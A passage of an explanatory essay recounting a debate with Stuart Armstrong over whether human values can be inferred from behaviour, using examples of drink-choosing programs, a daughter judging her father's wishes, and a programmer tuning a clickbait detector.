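A commenter asked why it should be easier to learn how people infer each other's values than to learn the values themselves. Armstrong replied that researchers who learn how people infer values can apply the method to anybody, whereas learning Frank's values only informs them about Frank. He also thinks that the assumptions people use to infer values are part of what defines human values, which he regards as interpretations.

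The commenter was not convinced. Suppose Clare thinks that her father wants to be on a ventilator, but would conclude that he doesn't if she had more time and information. A machine that copied her current method would copy her mistake. To correct it, the machine would need a description of how Clare's thinking falls short, which is the original problem again. The theorem applies to her method as much as to her father's preferences, because her statement about him is itself an act, and many combinations of assumptions and errors could have led her to make it.

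Armstrong agreed that extracting the assumptions is no easier than finding the preferences, but he didn't think either was impossible. The theorem assumes that the observer sees only what an agent does, but researchers might also look at how the agent decides. For example, two programs might both always pick tea, one because it stores a value for each drink and picks the drink with the higher value, the other because its only instruction is to pick tea. Someone who reads the code can see that only the first compares drinks. Armstrong would look for similar comparisons in people's mental models, where they represent one situation as better than another. He adds the normative assumption that these comparisons correspond to what the person really prefers.

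This removes some of the unwanted explanations, but I don't think it removes all. A third program might work like the reversed account of Ruth, storing −0.8 for tea and −0.3 for coffee and picking the lower value. We can't tell from its code whether a low number means that the program dislikes the drink or is just how the programmer chose to record liking. In a person, researchers might settle this by finding that the same brain activity accompanies pleasure, but they would then be assuming that pleasure matters.

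The commenter also argued that researchers looking inside Clare's brain would have to tell her own likes and dislikes from those of her father, Frank, as she imagines him. When she imagines what he would want, her brain contains a small model of him that includes his likes and dislikes. The commenter predicted that most neuroscientists would say they could not do any of this within ten years, and Armstrong admitted that he might have been glib about neuroscience. Even so, the commenter said they were more optimistic about this than about any other approach to learning human values.

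### How a programmer's judgement gets in

Programmers already put their own assumptions into machines, as Armstrong's clickbait programmer does. Suppose the first version of her detector flags several recipe headlines. She feels that people who click on a recipe really want it, so she adjusts the settings until the recipes get through. But readers clicked on the recipes just as they clicked on the celebrity gossip, so she can't have learned from the clicks that only the gossip was a mistake. She got that judgment from her own E. A colleague who thinks readers really want gossip would build a different detector from the same clicks.

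If the programmer uses the detector on something new, such as titles for short videos, it may do badly, as Armstrong expects. It has learned from her verdicts on old headlines, but it lacks the faculty she used to reach them. She could now ask a language model to judge the titles instead, and it would probably do better because it has learned from many people's judgements about many subjects. She would still have to decide whether its answers were good enough, most likely by checking whether she agreed with them.
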